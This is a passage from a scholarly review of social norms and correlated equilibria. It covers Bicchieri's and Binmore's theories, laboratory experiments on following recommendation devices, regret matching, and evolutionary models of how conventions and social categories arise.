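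This example goes beyond Aumann's definition, in which signals guide people's actions without changing their payoffs. Here the cue also determines what each player wants. The difference matters for efforts to change behaviour. A clear signal may be enough to move a group from one good equilibrium to another. In a prisoner's dilemma, the signal must also remind people of a rule they already care about, so it will have no effect on people who have no such rule.

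### What happens when expectations change?

Bicchieri's theory predicts that people's behaviour will change with their expectations even if their material payoffs do not. Bicchieri and Alex Chavez tested this in 2010 with an ultimatum game that the Stanford entry describes. The proposer could choose an equal split of $5 each, an $8 to $2 split in his own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair.

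The experimenters then varied what the responders knew. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see that the proposer had used it. When responders did not know about the coin, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin. When responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an $8–$2 split came from the coin or from the proposer, the $8–$2 split was the most common choice.

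A stable preference for fair outcomes cannot explain this pattern, because the possible divisions were the same in all three conditions. But a selfish proposer who feared rejection might behave the same way. He would toss the coin when responders could see that he had been fair, and choose the $8–$2 split when they could not tell whether he or the coin had chosen it. The results show that shared ideas of fairness affect behaviour, partly through what people think they can get away with, but not that the proposers cared about fairness themselves. Bicchieri's definition allows for people who comply only because others may punish them.

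A norm is weaker when the situation suggests two rules, because people can follow the one that benefits them more. In a trust game by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri (2010), an investor could send money to a trustee, who could then return some of it. When both started with the same amount, returning money both reciprocated the investor's trust and made their payoffs more equal, and most trustees returned some. When the investor started with twice as much, the trustee could make their payoffs equal only by returning nothing, and most did. Investors correctly expected to get less back.

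In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) shifted dictators' expectations toward either fairness or selfishness in dictator games. When empirical and normative expectations conflicted, what dictators thought others would do predicted their choices. What they thought others considered right had no significant effect once this was controlled for. The result supports the claim that normative expectations are not enough on their own, but gives less support to the claim that they add something to empirical ones.

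Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) developed a way to measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They asked participants how socially appropriate each possible action was in several versions of the dictator game. Participants earned money if their rating matched the most common one in their group, so they had to report what they thought others considered appropriate rather than their own opinion. This makes the task a coordination game like Schelling's number game. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would behave in each version. Arthur Schram and Gary Charness (2015) changed these beliefs directly. They told dictators what a group of uninvolved people thought the dictators ought to do, and found that this advice affected their choices.

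Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) also measured how much people care about norms, using a separate task to estimate each person's sensitivity. *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini 2024) describes Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model, in which a person loses utility in proportion to the distance between their action and the most appropriate one. In repeated public goods games, where everybody gains if everybody contributes but each person does better by contributing nothing, groups of sensitive people kept cooperating even though they could not punish each other. In groups of insensitive people, contributions fell, as they usually do in such games. Gintis's theory also needs this kind of evidence.

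Other evidence suggests that expectations about other people are only part of the explanation. In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (2010), a reply to Gintis and other critics, Bicchieri discusses how social norms relate to personal ones. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, conclude from a two-part experiment that people's own views of what is right also affect their economic behavior. If so, some cooperation may continue even if people lose the expectations on which Bicchieri's norms depend.

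### One meeting or many?

Binmore also treats norms as equilibria, but he thinks Bicchieri is modelling the wrong game. People do not evolve or grow up playing one-off games with strangers. For Binmore, the "game of life" repeats indefinitely, and a norm selects one of its many equilibria. Participants in a one-off experiment behave as they would in a similar situation at home. One group playing a public goods game, for example, recognised it as *harambee*, a familiar practice, and acted accordingly. Binmore therefore does not need to assume that norms change what people want.

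The two theories can produce almost the same game. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability 2/3, and players choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other player defects. Multiplying each expected total by 1/3 gives the following payoffs on the scale of a single round.

| | Other cooperates until crossed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until crossed** | 3, 3 | 0.67, 2.33 |
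| **Always defect** | 2.33, 0.67 | 1, 1 |

When k is 3, the simple form of Bicchieri's game has payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1 in the same positions. Both games have one equilibrium in which the players cooperate and one in which they defect. A player in the repeated game will cooperate only if they think there is at least a 1/3 chance that the other is a cooperator. Both theories therefore explain cooperation by confidence in other people. They disagree about what makes betrayal unattractive. For Binmore it is the loss of future cooperation, and for Bicchieri it is a change in the player's preferences.

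Grose and Paternotte think this disagreement prevents theorists from simply combining the two accounts. In a repeated game, punishment is one of the moves, as when a player answers defection with defection. In Bicchieri's theory, fear of punishment is one reason preferences change. If a theorist used her transformed game as the single round of Binmore's repeated game, it would be unclear whether to represent a particular act of punishment as a move or through the changed preferences.

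Daniel Hausman (2008) found a related problem in her utility function. If the deduction stood for expected punishment, it would depend only on a person's own violations. In Lahno's example, however, a cooperator whose partner defects also loses 3, although she has violated nothing. The deduction makes more sense as resentment at a broken norm. But resentment cannot explain compliance out of fear, which Bicchieri also wants to include. The simple version above avoids the problem by applying the deduction only to the violator.

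In Bicchieri's transformed prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so players need a reason to expect cooperation. Grose and Paternotte therefore go too far when they say that the new preferences make compliance the only rational choice, and that her norms do not need to help players coordinate as a result.

Grose and Paternotte's stronger criticism is that both theories can explain almost any behaviour. In repeated public goods games, contributions usually fall over time. Binmore can say that players are learning that the experiment differs from everyday life, and Bicchieri can say that their expectations have changed. Grose and Paternotte discuss an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker (1988) with two series of ten rounds each. When the players could talk before a series, contributions were higher and sometimes rose during it, and the effect of talking before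 the first series lasted into the second. This is awkward for Binmore, because in any equilibrium of such a game contributions should fall at least in the last round. He can answer that the players needed more time to learn, or that they never quite believed the game would end. Bicchieri can say that conversation triggered a norm, and if contributions had fallen she could have said that the norm had lapsed.

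Measuring expectations would make both explanations easier to test. Researchers could ask players before every round what they expect others to do and what they think others consider right. Bicchieri's theory predicts that cooperation falls after these beliefs weaken, so if cooperation fell while they stayed strong, that would count against it. The test of Binmore's explanation is whether people with long experience of one-off games with strangers stop cooperating even though they still expect others to cooperate.

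### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

Ross and colleagues accept that conditional preferences are central to norms but think Bicchieri has not taken the idea far enough. They say she and her co-authors tend to fall back on ordinary social preferences, such as a taste for fairness, when analysing their own experiments. They also doubt her sharp distinction between social norms, which depend on expectations, and moral rules, which do not. In their view, hardly anyone would keep following a burdensome rule if they expected nobody else to follow it.

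Their alternative is conditional game theory, which Stirling developed to represent people who are unsure what they want and are influenced by what others want. It has three stages. In the first, socialisation, each person's payoffs depend on the preferences of the people who influence them. In the second, diffusion, the theory combines these influences across the whole social network, the way statisticians multiply conditional probabilities to get a joint probability. In the third, deduction, it calculates each person's final payoffs and solves the resulting game with a standard concept such as Nash equilibrium.

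Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.8 to cooperating and 0.2 to defecting. Bob, who is undecided, would give cooperation a weight of 0.9 if Ann favoured it and 0.3 if she favoured defection. His own weight on cooperation is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Bob responds to what Ann wants, whereas Bicchieri's players respond to what others do and expect of them. If nobody influenced anyone else, the theory would reduce to ordinary game theory. It can also handle mutual influence.

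Conditional game theory could help explain how preferences change when people live under a norm for a long time. The economist Timur Kuran has described norms that survive because people hide their real preferences, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil. People may later come to like what they once only pretended to like. Ross and colleagues note that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model cannot represent such norms, because it covers only norms that benefit society more as more people follow them, and it keeps people's underlying preferences fixed.

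So far, the evidence for conditional game theory is much weaker than the evidence for conditional expectations. Ross and colleagues (2024) simulate a public goods game in which four players can each contribute $50, $25 or nothing, and the norm is to contribute $25. They present the simulation as a demonstration that the method works, not as a theory of how real norms develop. To test conditional game theory, researchers would need to measure who influences whom before a game begins, then show that these measurements predict people's choices better than their expectations do.

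## Do people follow shared signals in the laboratory?

The experiments on Bicchieri's theory change what people believe about a rule, while another group of experiments tests the signal itself. Experimenters have strangers play a game with several equilibria, announce a device that recommends actions, explain its probabilities, and count how often people follow the recommendations. With a well-chosen device, people follow them about three-quarters of the time. This changes how they play but does not always raise their earnings.

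### Good and bad recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people play chicken against changing opponents. Each player gets 7 if both hold back and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player pushes ahead with probability 2/5 and earns 5.4 on average.

Everyone played 20 rounds without recommendations and 20 with them. In the rounds with recommendations, the computer drew a pair of actions from a distribution that everyone knew, and showed each player only their own action. The experimenters told subjects that following the recommendations was optional, and used a quiz to check that they understood this. Each of four groups of 48 people used a different device. All the devices in the table except the last are correlated equilibria. The "by chance" column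 gives the share of recommendations that people would match if they ignored the device and played the mixed equilibrium.

| Device | Expected payoff if all obey | Share obeyed | By chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards, as in Aumann's example | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss: one goes, the other holds back | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| As the coin, but sends both ahead 20% of the time | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
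| Tells both to hold back 80% of the time | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| No device | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The last device tests whether people simply do as an experimenter suggests. If both players always obeyed it, they would earn more than in any correlated equilibrium that treats them equally. But when a player is told to hold back, there is an 8/9 chance that the other has been told the same, so the player expects to earn 8 by pushing ahead and 6.56 by obeying. Subjects learned this as they played, obeying about 75 per cent of the recommendations to hold back in the early rounds and just over half in the last ones. Overall, they played much as they did with no device.

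Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations only if these come from a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria. The third device supports the claim about pay, since it is a correlated equilibrium with low payoffs and people mostly ignored it. But it also gave them little reason to obey. Even if everyone else obeyed, a player told to push ahead could expect 6 from obeying and 5.67 from holding back. At the rates at which the subjects actually obeyed, both choices were worth about 5.4. With the three cards, by the same calculation, a player told to hold back still gained about 0.5 by obeying. The experiment therefore can't show whether people ignored the third device because its payoffs were low or because they gained so little by obeying it.

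The payoffs support the theory less well than the rates of obedience do. The private signals from the three cards should earn players more than a public coin. In the experiment they earned slightly less, though the differences in earnings between the four devices were not statistically significant. Players collided in 14 per cent of rounds with the cards, which never send both ahead, and in 16 per cent with no device. Players earned no more with the cards than with the coin even though the experimenters had told everybody the true odds, which gave players the common prior that theorists of norms have to assume.

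In the rounds without a device, the two players' choices were statistically independent. This result is consistent with Aumann's theorem, but it suggests that strangers who share only the rules of the game will not correlate their choices without a device.

### Doubt about the other player

An earlier experiment, *Recommended play and correlated equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007), points to one reason why people disobey. Its subjects played a game of chicken in which each player gets 39 if both hold back and 3 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. Three times in four, the device told one player to push ahead and the other to hold back. The rest of the time it told both to hold back. If everyone obeyed, each player would average 31.1, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium (Duffy and Feltovich give 20.4). Subjects followed about 80 per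 cent of the recommendations and earned well above the mixed equilibrium's payoff, but less than full obedience would have paid.

This device leaves no margin for error, because a player told to hold back expects the same payoff from obeying as from pushing ahead. There is a 0.6 probability that the other player has been told to push ahead, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 = 21 for holding back and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 48 = 21 for pushing ahead. If the other players disobey a fifth of the time, whatever they are told, holding back yields 22.2 and pushing ahead 22.8. The device is therefore not a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense.

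Cason and Sharma also matched people with robots that always followed recommendations, and told them so. Now the device worked. It still worked when another person received the robot's earnings, so people had not been disobeying in order to keep a rival from doing well. Cason and Sharma attribute the failures among humans to uncertainty about what the other player expects and will do. (Against a robot, holding back costs nothing on average and is also the less risky choice, which may have helped.)

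In Duffy and Feltovich's data, subjects were also more likely to follow the signal when doing so had more often been the best reply in earlier rounds, though this explained only a small part of their behaviour.

Other features of the game affect obedience in ways the theory does not predict. Bone, Drouvelis and Ray, in *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*, compared a public and a private device in chicken and in two versions of the battle of the sexes. They chose payoffs that made both devices equally good in equilibrium, yet obedience differed significantly across treatments. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, report that the group also found that people obey less when the game has an outcome with a higher joint payoff that the device does not recommend.

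### Recommendations that favour one side

A traffic light treats drivers equally over time, but at any given moment one of them has to wait. Anbarcı and colleagues tested whether the size of this momentary inequality matters. They recruited 288 people in Istanbul for six versions of the battle of the sexes, relabelled so that the players have to choose different actions. If they do, the favoured player gets M and the other gets n. Otherwise, both get nothing. A computer picked the favoured player at random and gave each player a recommended action. If both followed the recommendations, each would earn between 4 and 10 on average, depending on the game, compared with 0.9 to 4.6 in the mixed equilibrium.

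| Payoffs M and n | Favoured player obeys | Other player obeys | Confidence the other player needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% | 87.5% |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 91% |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 93% |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 59% |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% | 65% |

Players favoured by the signal nearly always followed it. The others followed it less often when the gap between the payoffs was larger or when they had less to lose by disobeying. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes, and think some people knowingly gave up a small payoff so that both players would get nothing.

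Self-interest and a little doubt about whether the other player will obey would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the unfavoured player thinks the favoured one will obey with probability q. The expected payoff is n × q from obeying and M × (1 − q) from disobeying, so a self-interested player would obey only if q is at least M/(M + n), the figure in the last column. When the payoffs were 13 and 1, favoured players obeyed 91.7 per cent of the time and the threshold was 92.9 per cent, so an unfavoured player did slightly better by disobeying. The same was true when they were 10 and 1, and these were the only two games in which fewer than half of the unfavoured players obeyed. Repeating the experiment with obedient robots as the favoured players would help to tell the two explanations apart. If people still turned down a certain payoff of 1, doubt could not be the reason.

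In another set of rounds, one player in each pair decided whether the pair would receive recommendations. These players asked for recommendations 78 per cent of the time, and about as often in the very unequal games as in the others. People also followed unfavourable recommendations more often in these rounds, perhaps because they had asked for them. But these rounds always came last, so the reason may be experience.

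Anbarcı and colleagues quote Schelling's remark that the white line in the middle of a road could favour one side considerably before the other side gained by ignoring it. The experiments support this up to a point. When the losing side still got 7, about four in five accepted their part, even if the winners got 13. According to the same paper, Kurz and colleagues varied how often the device favoured each player in a 2017 study and found little effect on obedience. That fits Lahno's view that a norm can last even if it always favours the same people. But a few rounds in a laboratory are weak evidence of how people behave after years on the losing side.

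In Kuang, Weber and Dana (2006), an adviser recommended a strategy in games where the players only wanted to match each other. The players took the advice less often if the adviser stood to earn money from it, though following it would have served them just as well. For the same reason, a norm may coordinate people less well if it visibly benefits those who promote it.

Arrangements that bind the loser in advance have done worse than ordinary recommendations. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) offered players a coarse correlated equilibrium, a lottery that people would accept before the draw but not always after it. In the game of theirs that Skyrms reproduces, a lottery of this kind pays 3.33 on average, against 3 in the Nash equilibrium. Players could either commit to the lottery, which a computer then carried out for them, or choose for themselves. A large majority chose for themselves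 and played the Nash equilibrium, so the lottery failed because most people never entered it, not because losers backed out. The gain was small and the Nash equilibrium was easy to find, so Skyrms would like to see the test repeated in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

### Signals without a meaning

A recommendation to "hold back" specifies an action, but most of the signals in social norms, such as a red light or the order of arrival, do not. This makes no difference in theory, but in practice players have to agree on which action goes with which signal, which is a second coordination problem.

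In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) measured how hard this second problem is. They had 214 students in Hong Kong play 60 rounds of a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 9 and 3 and actions called X and Y. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 2.25 on average, while following a fair coin that both can see would give each 6. In some groups the computer announced X or Y to both players at random before each round. In others it announced @ or #, and in the rest it announced nothing. The experimenters never called the announcements recommendations or hinted that they might be useful.

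When people met a randomly chosen member of their group each round, the results were these:

| Announcement | Rounds coordinated | Last ten rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 5.47 |
| @ or # | 58% | 67% | 3.48 |
| None | 55% | 60% | 3.29 |

Announcements that named an action solved the coordination problem almost completely. This is the clearest success for shared signals in the literature. Announcing a symbol helped little, and the difference from no announcement was not significant. Some groups did learn to use the symbols, and one of the nine coordinated in all of its last ten rounds. Different groups attached different meanings to the same symbol, as one would expect of a convention. Learning was slow, even with two symbols, two actions and only six people in a group.

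With a fixed partner, the announcements made no significant difference. Pairs coordinated in 86 per cent of rounds with X and Y, 91 per cent with the symbols and 87 per cent with no announcement. Many ignored the computer and took turns, which gives both players the same average as the coin without depending on luck. People who share a history can use it as their signal, so an external device matters most among strangers, the case that interests Gintis. Conversation can also coordinate people. In 1998, David Moreno and John Wooders ran a three-player game in which two players won if all three made the same choice between heads and tails, and the third won otherwise. When players could exchange messages first, the two allies' choices became highly correlated, though the experimenters had supplied no device.

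Economists use the term "sunspot" for a public event that affects behaviour only because people expect it to. Several experiments, including one by Ramon Marimon and colleagues (1993) and one by Duffy and Eric Fisher (2005), have tested whether sunspots can move a market or an economy between equilibria. Duffy and colleagues conclude from this work that people act on a sunspot only under two conditions. Doing so must be in their interest given that others do, which is the obedience condition again, and a precedent or an obvious interpretation must make clear which action goes with each signal.

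These findings limit what the successful experiments with recommendations can show about norms. An experimenter announces the signal, gives its exact odds, and usually words it as an instruction. A society has to supply all of this in other ways. Duffy and Feltovich acknowledge that even the word "recommendation" may have encouraged some obedience. But people may not need to be told the odds. *Learning correlated equilibria* (2019) simulated artificial agents that began without knowing how often the device sent each signal. It reports that they learned from experience to play the games' correlated equilibria, in roughly the way human subjects did. This is evidence that learning could replace the announcement of the odds, but only for agents that already have a device that sends signals.

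### Asking people to design the traffic light

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the device, so the results don't show where a device might come from. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) gave subjects the role of Gintis's choreographer. Each subject designed recommendation devices for pairs of robots, which followed a recommendation only when doing so gave them the higher expected payoff. Subjects earned money for a device only if the robots would follow every recommendation, and they earned more the better the device was for the worse-off robot. They had five attempts at each of five games.

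In the battle of the sexes, 79 per cent of participants found the best device, which is a fair coin toss between the two equilibria. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other does not, 73 per cent did. In two versions of chicken, only 18 and 30 per cent found the best device, which sometimes tells both players to hold back, but more than 90 per cent found one that the robots would obey. So most people can invent something like a traffic light.

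Subjects had the most trouble with the prisoner's dilemma. The best device tells both robots to defect, but only 37 per cent of subjects found it. Many still recommended mutual cooperation on their last attempt, although the robots had no feelings to appeal to and the recommendation reduced the subjects' own earnings. Anufriev and colleagues think that people do not separate their own cooperative outlook from that of the players they are trying to direct. A person who designs a rule for others may therefore recommend what would be best if everyone obeyed, without considering whether they would.

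## How can a shared signal arise without a designer?

Some animals settle disputes by rules that nobody designed. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with the hawk-dove game, which Gintis later borrowed for his territory example. The animals need no beliefs about their rivals, because a behaviour spreads if those that inherit it leave more offspring. Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any rare alternative. Animals using the strategy must do better against each other than a rare mutant does against them. If the two do equally well, the animals using the strategy must do better against the mutant than mutants do against each other.

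With Gintis's payoffs, animals that ignore the order of arrival fight with probability 2/3 and earn 0.67 on average. If a few mutants appear that fight when they arrive first and yield when they arrive second, a strategy Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", they also earn 0.67 against the rest of the population. But when two mutants meet, each earns 2 on average, while an ordinary animal that meets a mutant earns only 1.33. The mutants never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so their share grows. They displace the old equilibrium even though it is still a Nash equilibrium.

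The opposite rule would spread in the same way. When a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, loses its hiding place, it may run into another spider's, and the occupant then leaves to look for a new one. Respect for the first to arrive seems much more common. The best-known case is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight. Nick Davies found in 1978 that the resident always won. When he got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, their contest lasted about ten times as long as usual, as expected if each was acting as the resident. Stutt and Willmer found in 1998 that the warmer male tended to win, and a male who has been sitting in the sun is usually warmer. If they are right, the order of arrival partly indicates who would win a fight, so it is not a pure signal.

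Correlation can also come from who meets whom. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms pointed out that evolutionary models usually pair individuals at random, and showed that a dominated strategy can spread if like tends to meet like. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a fraction r of meetings pair two individuals of the same type and the rest are random. A few cooperators among many defectors earn about 3r each and the defectors about 1, so cooperation starts to spread when r is above 1/3. It can take over completely when r is above 1/2. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no signal makes cooperation an equilibrium, because each individual here has a fixed type, and one who could choose would still gain by defecting.

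### Regret matching

People can also adjust within a lifetime, by learning from what happened to them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule for doing so that they call regret matching. After each round, a player who has just taken action j does the following:

1. He looks back at every round in which he took j, and works out how much more or less he would have earned from another action q if the other player had done the same as before.
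2. He adds up these differences and divides by the number of rounds played so far. If the result is positive, it is his regret for not having played q. If it is negative, his regret is zero.
3. He switches to q with a probability equal to the regret divided by a fixed number, which must be large enough that he always has some chance of staying with j. Otherwise he plays j again.

For example, two drivers might play Aumann's game of chicken repeatedly, with 20 as the fixed number. Each gets 6 if both hold back and nothing if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. In one possible run, both push ahead in round 1, and driver 1 then happens to switch.

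| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's chance of switching next | Driver 2's chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | push ahead, 0 | push ahead, 0 | 2/20 = 10% | 2/20 = 10% |
| 2 | hold back, 2 | push ahead, 7 | 0 | 0.5/20 = 2.5% |
| 3 | hold back, 2 | push ahead, 7 | 0 | 0 |

After round 1, each driver would have earned 2 more by holding back, and driver 1 happens to switch. After round 2, he has nothing to regret, because pushing ahead would have lowered his payoff from 2 to 0. By holding back, driver 2 would have gained 2 in round 1 and lost 1 in round 2, for a total gain of 1, or an average of 0.5 per round. After round 3 her total is zero, and from then on it falls by 1 each round, so neither driver switches again and driver 1 always gives way. If driver 2 had switched after round 1 instead, she would always give way. The drivers were identical at the start, and a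 single random switch determined which of them gives way.

If p(j, k) is the share of rounds in which the players took actions j and k, the average difference in step 2 equals the left side of the obedience condition with its sign reversed. So when no player has any regret, the frequencies of play satisfy every obedience condition, which makes them a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if all the players follow the procedure, their regrets shrink to zero with probability one, so the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

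In the example they approach a single point in that set, but the theorem also allows them to drift forever from one correlated equilibrium towards another. The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome either, since the set for chicken includes both the custom in which driver 1 always gives way and the mixed equilibrium with its collisions.

The history of play takes the place of the mediator. Players randomize independently in each round, but their chances of switching depend on their shared history, so their actions are correlated over many rounds. A player needs to know only his own payoff function and the history of play. In a later article, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell give a procedure that requires only his own past actions and the payoffs he has received. He need not know how many other players there are, and if the frequencies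 of play settle, they still settle on a correlated equilibrium.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had reached a similar result in 1997 using forecasts. When a driver's forecasts are calibrated, the other driver pushes ahead in about 30 per cent of the rounds in which she gives him a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If every player makes calibrated forecasts and plays a best reply to them, the frequencies again approach the set of correlated equilibria. The reasoning is the same as in Aumann's 1987 theorem, except that here the forecasts distinguish the situations.

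These results bear on the dispute about common priors because the players begin with no beliefs about each other, yet the record of their play ends up with the properties that Aumann derived from a common prior. Gintis needed culture to supply that agreement, but experience can sometimes supply it instead. The theorems concern a fixed set of players over a very long run, however, so little follows from them about strangers who meet once.

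*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people in the laboratory reach an efficient correlated equilibrium when nobody sends them signals. In a game that resembles matching pennies, average play was close to a correlated equilibrium that is more efficient than the game's only Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, however, average play in some treatments came close to the Nash equilibrium in which one player always gives way, as in the table above, and in others the players colluded. If collusion meant that both held back, it was not a correlated equilibrium of the single game, and the prospect of later rounds probably sustained it.

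### Naming a face

In *The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed pairs of participants online a photograph of a face and asked each person to type a name for it. Both earned a small sum if the names matched and lost a small sum if they didn't. Each then saw the partner's answer and moved on to another partner, for up to 40 rounds. Participants didn't know how large the group was, and they received no reward for agreement across the whole group.

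The groups of 24 differed only in who could meet whom. When people always met the same four neighbours, they soon agreed with those neighbours, but different parts of the group kept different names. The same happened when each person had four fixed partners scattered at random through the group. When anyone could meet anyone, people failed to agree in most early rounds because they kept encountering new names, but within a few more rounds the whole group adopted a single name. Groups of 48 and 96 also reached complete agreement under free mixing. Different groups settled on different names.

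No participant could see the group's overall state, let alone direct it. Each successful match made a name a little more likely to be used in the next meeting, and mixing spread the names through the group before local customs could become fixed. The task was also easy because everyone wanted the same thing, and the name was itself the action, so nobody had to work out what a signal meant. The students in Hong Kong who saw @ or # did have to work that out, and the symbols did little to help the strangers among them.

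### Superstitions that coordinate

The theoretical biologists Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay take up that further problem in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (2019), where they ask whether evolution could take the place of Gintis's choreographer. In their model, a norm is a set of beliefs about natural events that don't affect anyone's payoff. Its prescriptions are beliefs about how to act when an event occurs, and its descriptions are beliefs about how other people will act. In a university press release, *How superstitions spread* (2019), Akçay gives the example of a cyclist who sees a black cat at a crossroads with no traffic light. The cyclist may believe that the cat means "stop", or that it means the approaching cyclist will stop.

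People in the model follow a norm only if its prescription is a best reply to the behaviour that its description leads them to expect. Morsky and Akçay call such a norm rational and any other norm null. People who hold null norms fall back on the best Nash equilibrium. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates the theory for two signals and two actions. This gives four possible prescriptions (act on the signal, do the opposite, always hold back, always push ahead) and four possible descriptions of the other person, which makes 16 norms.

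Suppose that three situations are equally likely at the crossing: both cyclists see a cat, only cyclist 1 does, or only cyclist 2 does. With Aumann's payoffs for chicken, the best plan for each description is this:

| What I expect the other cyclist to do | My best plan |
|---|---|
| Hold back on seeing a cat, otherwise push ahead | Hold back on seeing a cat, otherwise push ahead |
| Push ahead on seeing a cat, otherwise hold back | Always hold back |
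| Always hold back | Always push ahead |
| Always push ahead | Always hold back |

Each description has one best plan, so four of the 16 norms are rational and twelve are null. (Puelma Touzel reverses these numbers, which does not fit his definition.) Only the norm in the top row still works when everybody holds it, and Morsky and Akçay call such a norm consistent. "I always push ahead and others always hold back" is rational, but if everybody held this norm, they would collide at every meeting. It works only against people who always hold back, such as those who hold the norms in the second and bottom rows.

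The norms then compete, as people compare their earnings with those of others and copy the beliefs of those who do better. In the simplest mathematical version, replicator dynamics, a norm's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. In a population that has no beliefs about cats and plays the mixed equilibrium, everyone earns 4.67. If a few people start stopping for cats, they earn 4.67 against the others and 5 against each other, so their number grows, just as the bourgeois mutants' number did. Morsky says it may sometimes be rational to hold such irrational beliefs. In Puelma Touzel's simulations, a disturbance of about one part in a thousand was enough to move the population away from the mixed equilibrium. Morsky and Akçay prove that any evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent. Once such a norm has taken over, the cat works as a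 correlating device, and the population plays a correlated equilibrium.

The belief works only if the events are correlated across people, as when cyclists on two roads see the same cat. If one cyclist's chance of seeing a cat were unrelated to what the other saw, a sighting would carry no information about the other's behaviour. The same action would then be best with or without a cat, and no superstition about cats could help.

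The pattern of correlation also limits what an event can come to mean. In the three-situation example, "push ahead on seeing a cat" is not consistent, because both cyclists see a cat too often. If both saw one in fewer than a fifth of meetings and exactly one did in the rest, a cat could mean either "stop" or "go". Similarly, in Puelma Touzel's simulations, the opposite norm attracts a larger share of the possible starting points as the signal that stops both players becomes rarer. Morsky and Akçay also applied the model to bargaining, and report that some patterns of correlation in the environment make social dilemmas worse.

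In the cyclist example, the signal still comes from cats. Puelma Touzel sketches a version in which people base their choices on what two players did in the previous round, so past behaviour supplies the signal, much as it does in regret matching. He shows that the norm of following the signal is stable in this version too, but not that a population would come to adopt it.

### Which difference do people notice?

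Both models begin with a short list of events that people already attend to. Herrmann and Skyrms, in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* (2021), see this as a gap in the literature. Two people at a crossing differ in many ways, such as who came first, who is taller and who is on the right. If any of these differences would work equally well, it is unclear why a population would base its convention on one rather than another. Theorists have mostly studied how a convention spreads once some people follow it. Herrmann and Skyrms offer a simple model that also covers how the convention is invented, and present it as a base for further work.

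Several simulations suggest that two rules that look symmetrical are not always equally likely to arise. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), simulated cars adopt rules for a crossing, and "give way to the right" and "give way to the left" are both stable, as symmetry would suggest. But *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) reports a strong bias between two rules that look equally symmetrical. Individuals in that model learn whom to visit as well as how to behave. Hosts usually evolve to defer to guests, rather than following the rule of ownership, under which the host is aggressive and the visitor yields. This is probably because visitors decide where to go, so they return to hosts who give them the better share and stop visiting those who give them nothing.

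### Social categories as signals

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that easily noticed differences, such as sex, age, skin colour, dress and accent, become signals because they solve a common type of problem. In what *Convention for One Thought* calls a complementary coordination game, people succeed only if they do different things, as when one partner must cook while the other fetches water. If people have no way to tell themselves apart, they can do no better than choose a role at random, and they succeed half the time. Suppose instead that the population is split into two equal groups, and that group 1 cooks and group 2 fetches water whenever members of both meet. Those meetings always succeed, which raises the overall success rate under random pairing from 50 to 75 per cent. Among couples who always come from different groups, the rate reaches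 100 per cent. The groups need not differ in any ability relevant to the work.

When the roles are not equally attractive, the same mechanism produces inequality. Suppose two people divide 10. Each can demand 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. In a population without groups, the natural outcome is for everyone to demand 5. According to *New Social Contract Theory* (2023), a review of such models, the argument that equal division is likely to emerge is especially persuasive. In the main alternative, two-thirds of people demand 4 and one-third demand 6, so some money is lost to clashes and everyone gets only 4 on average.

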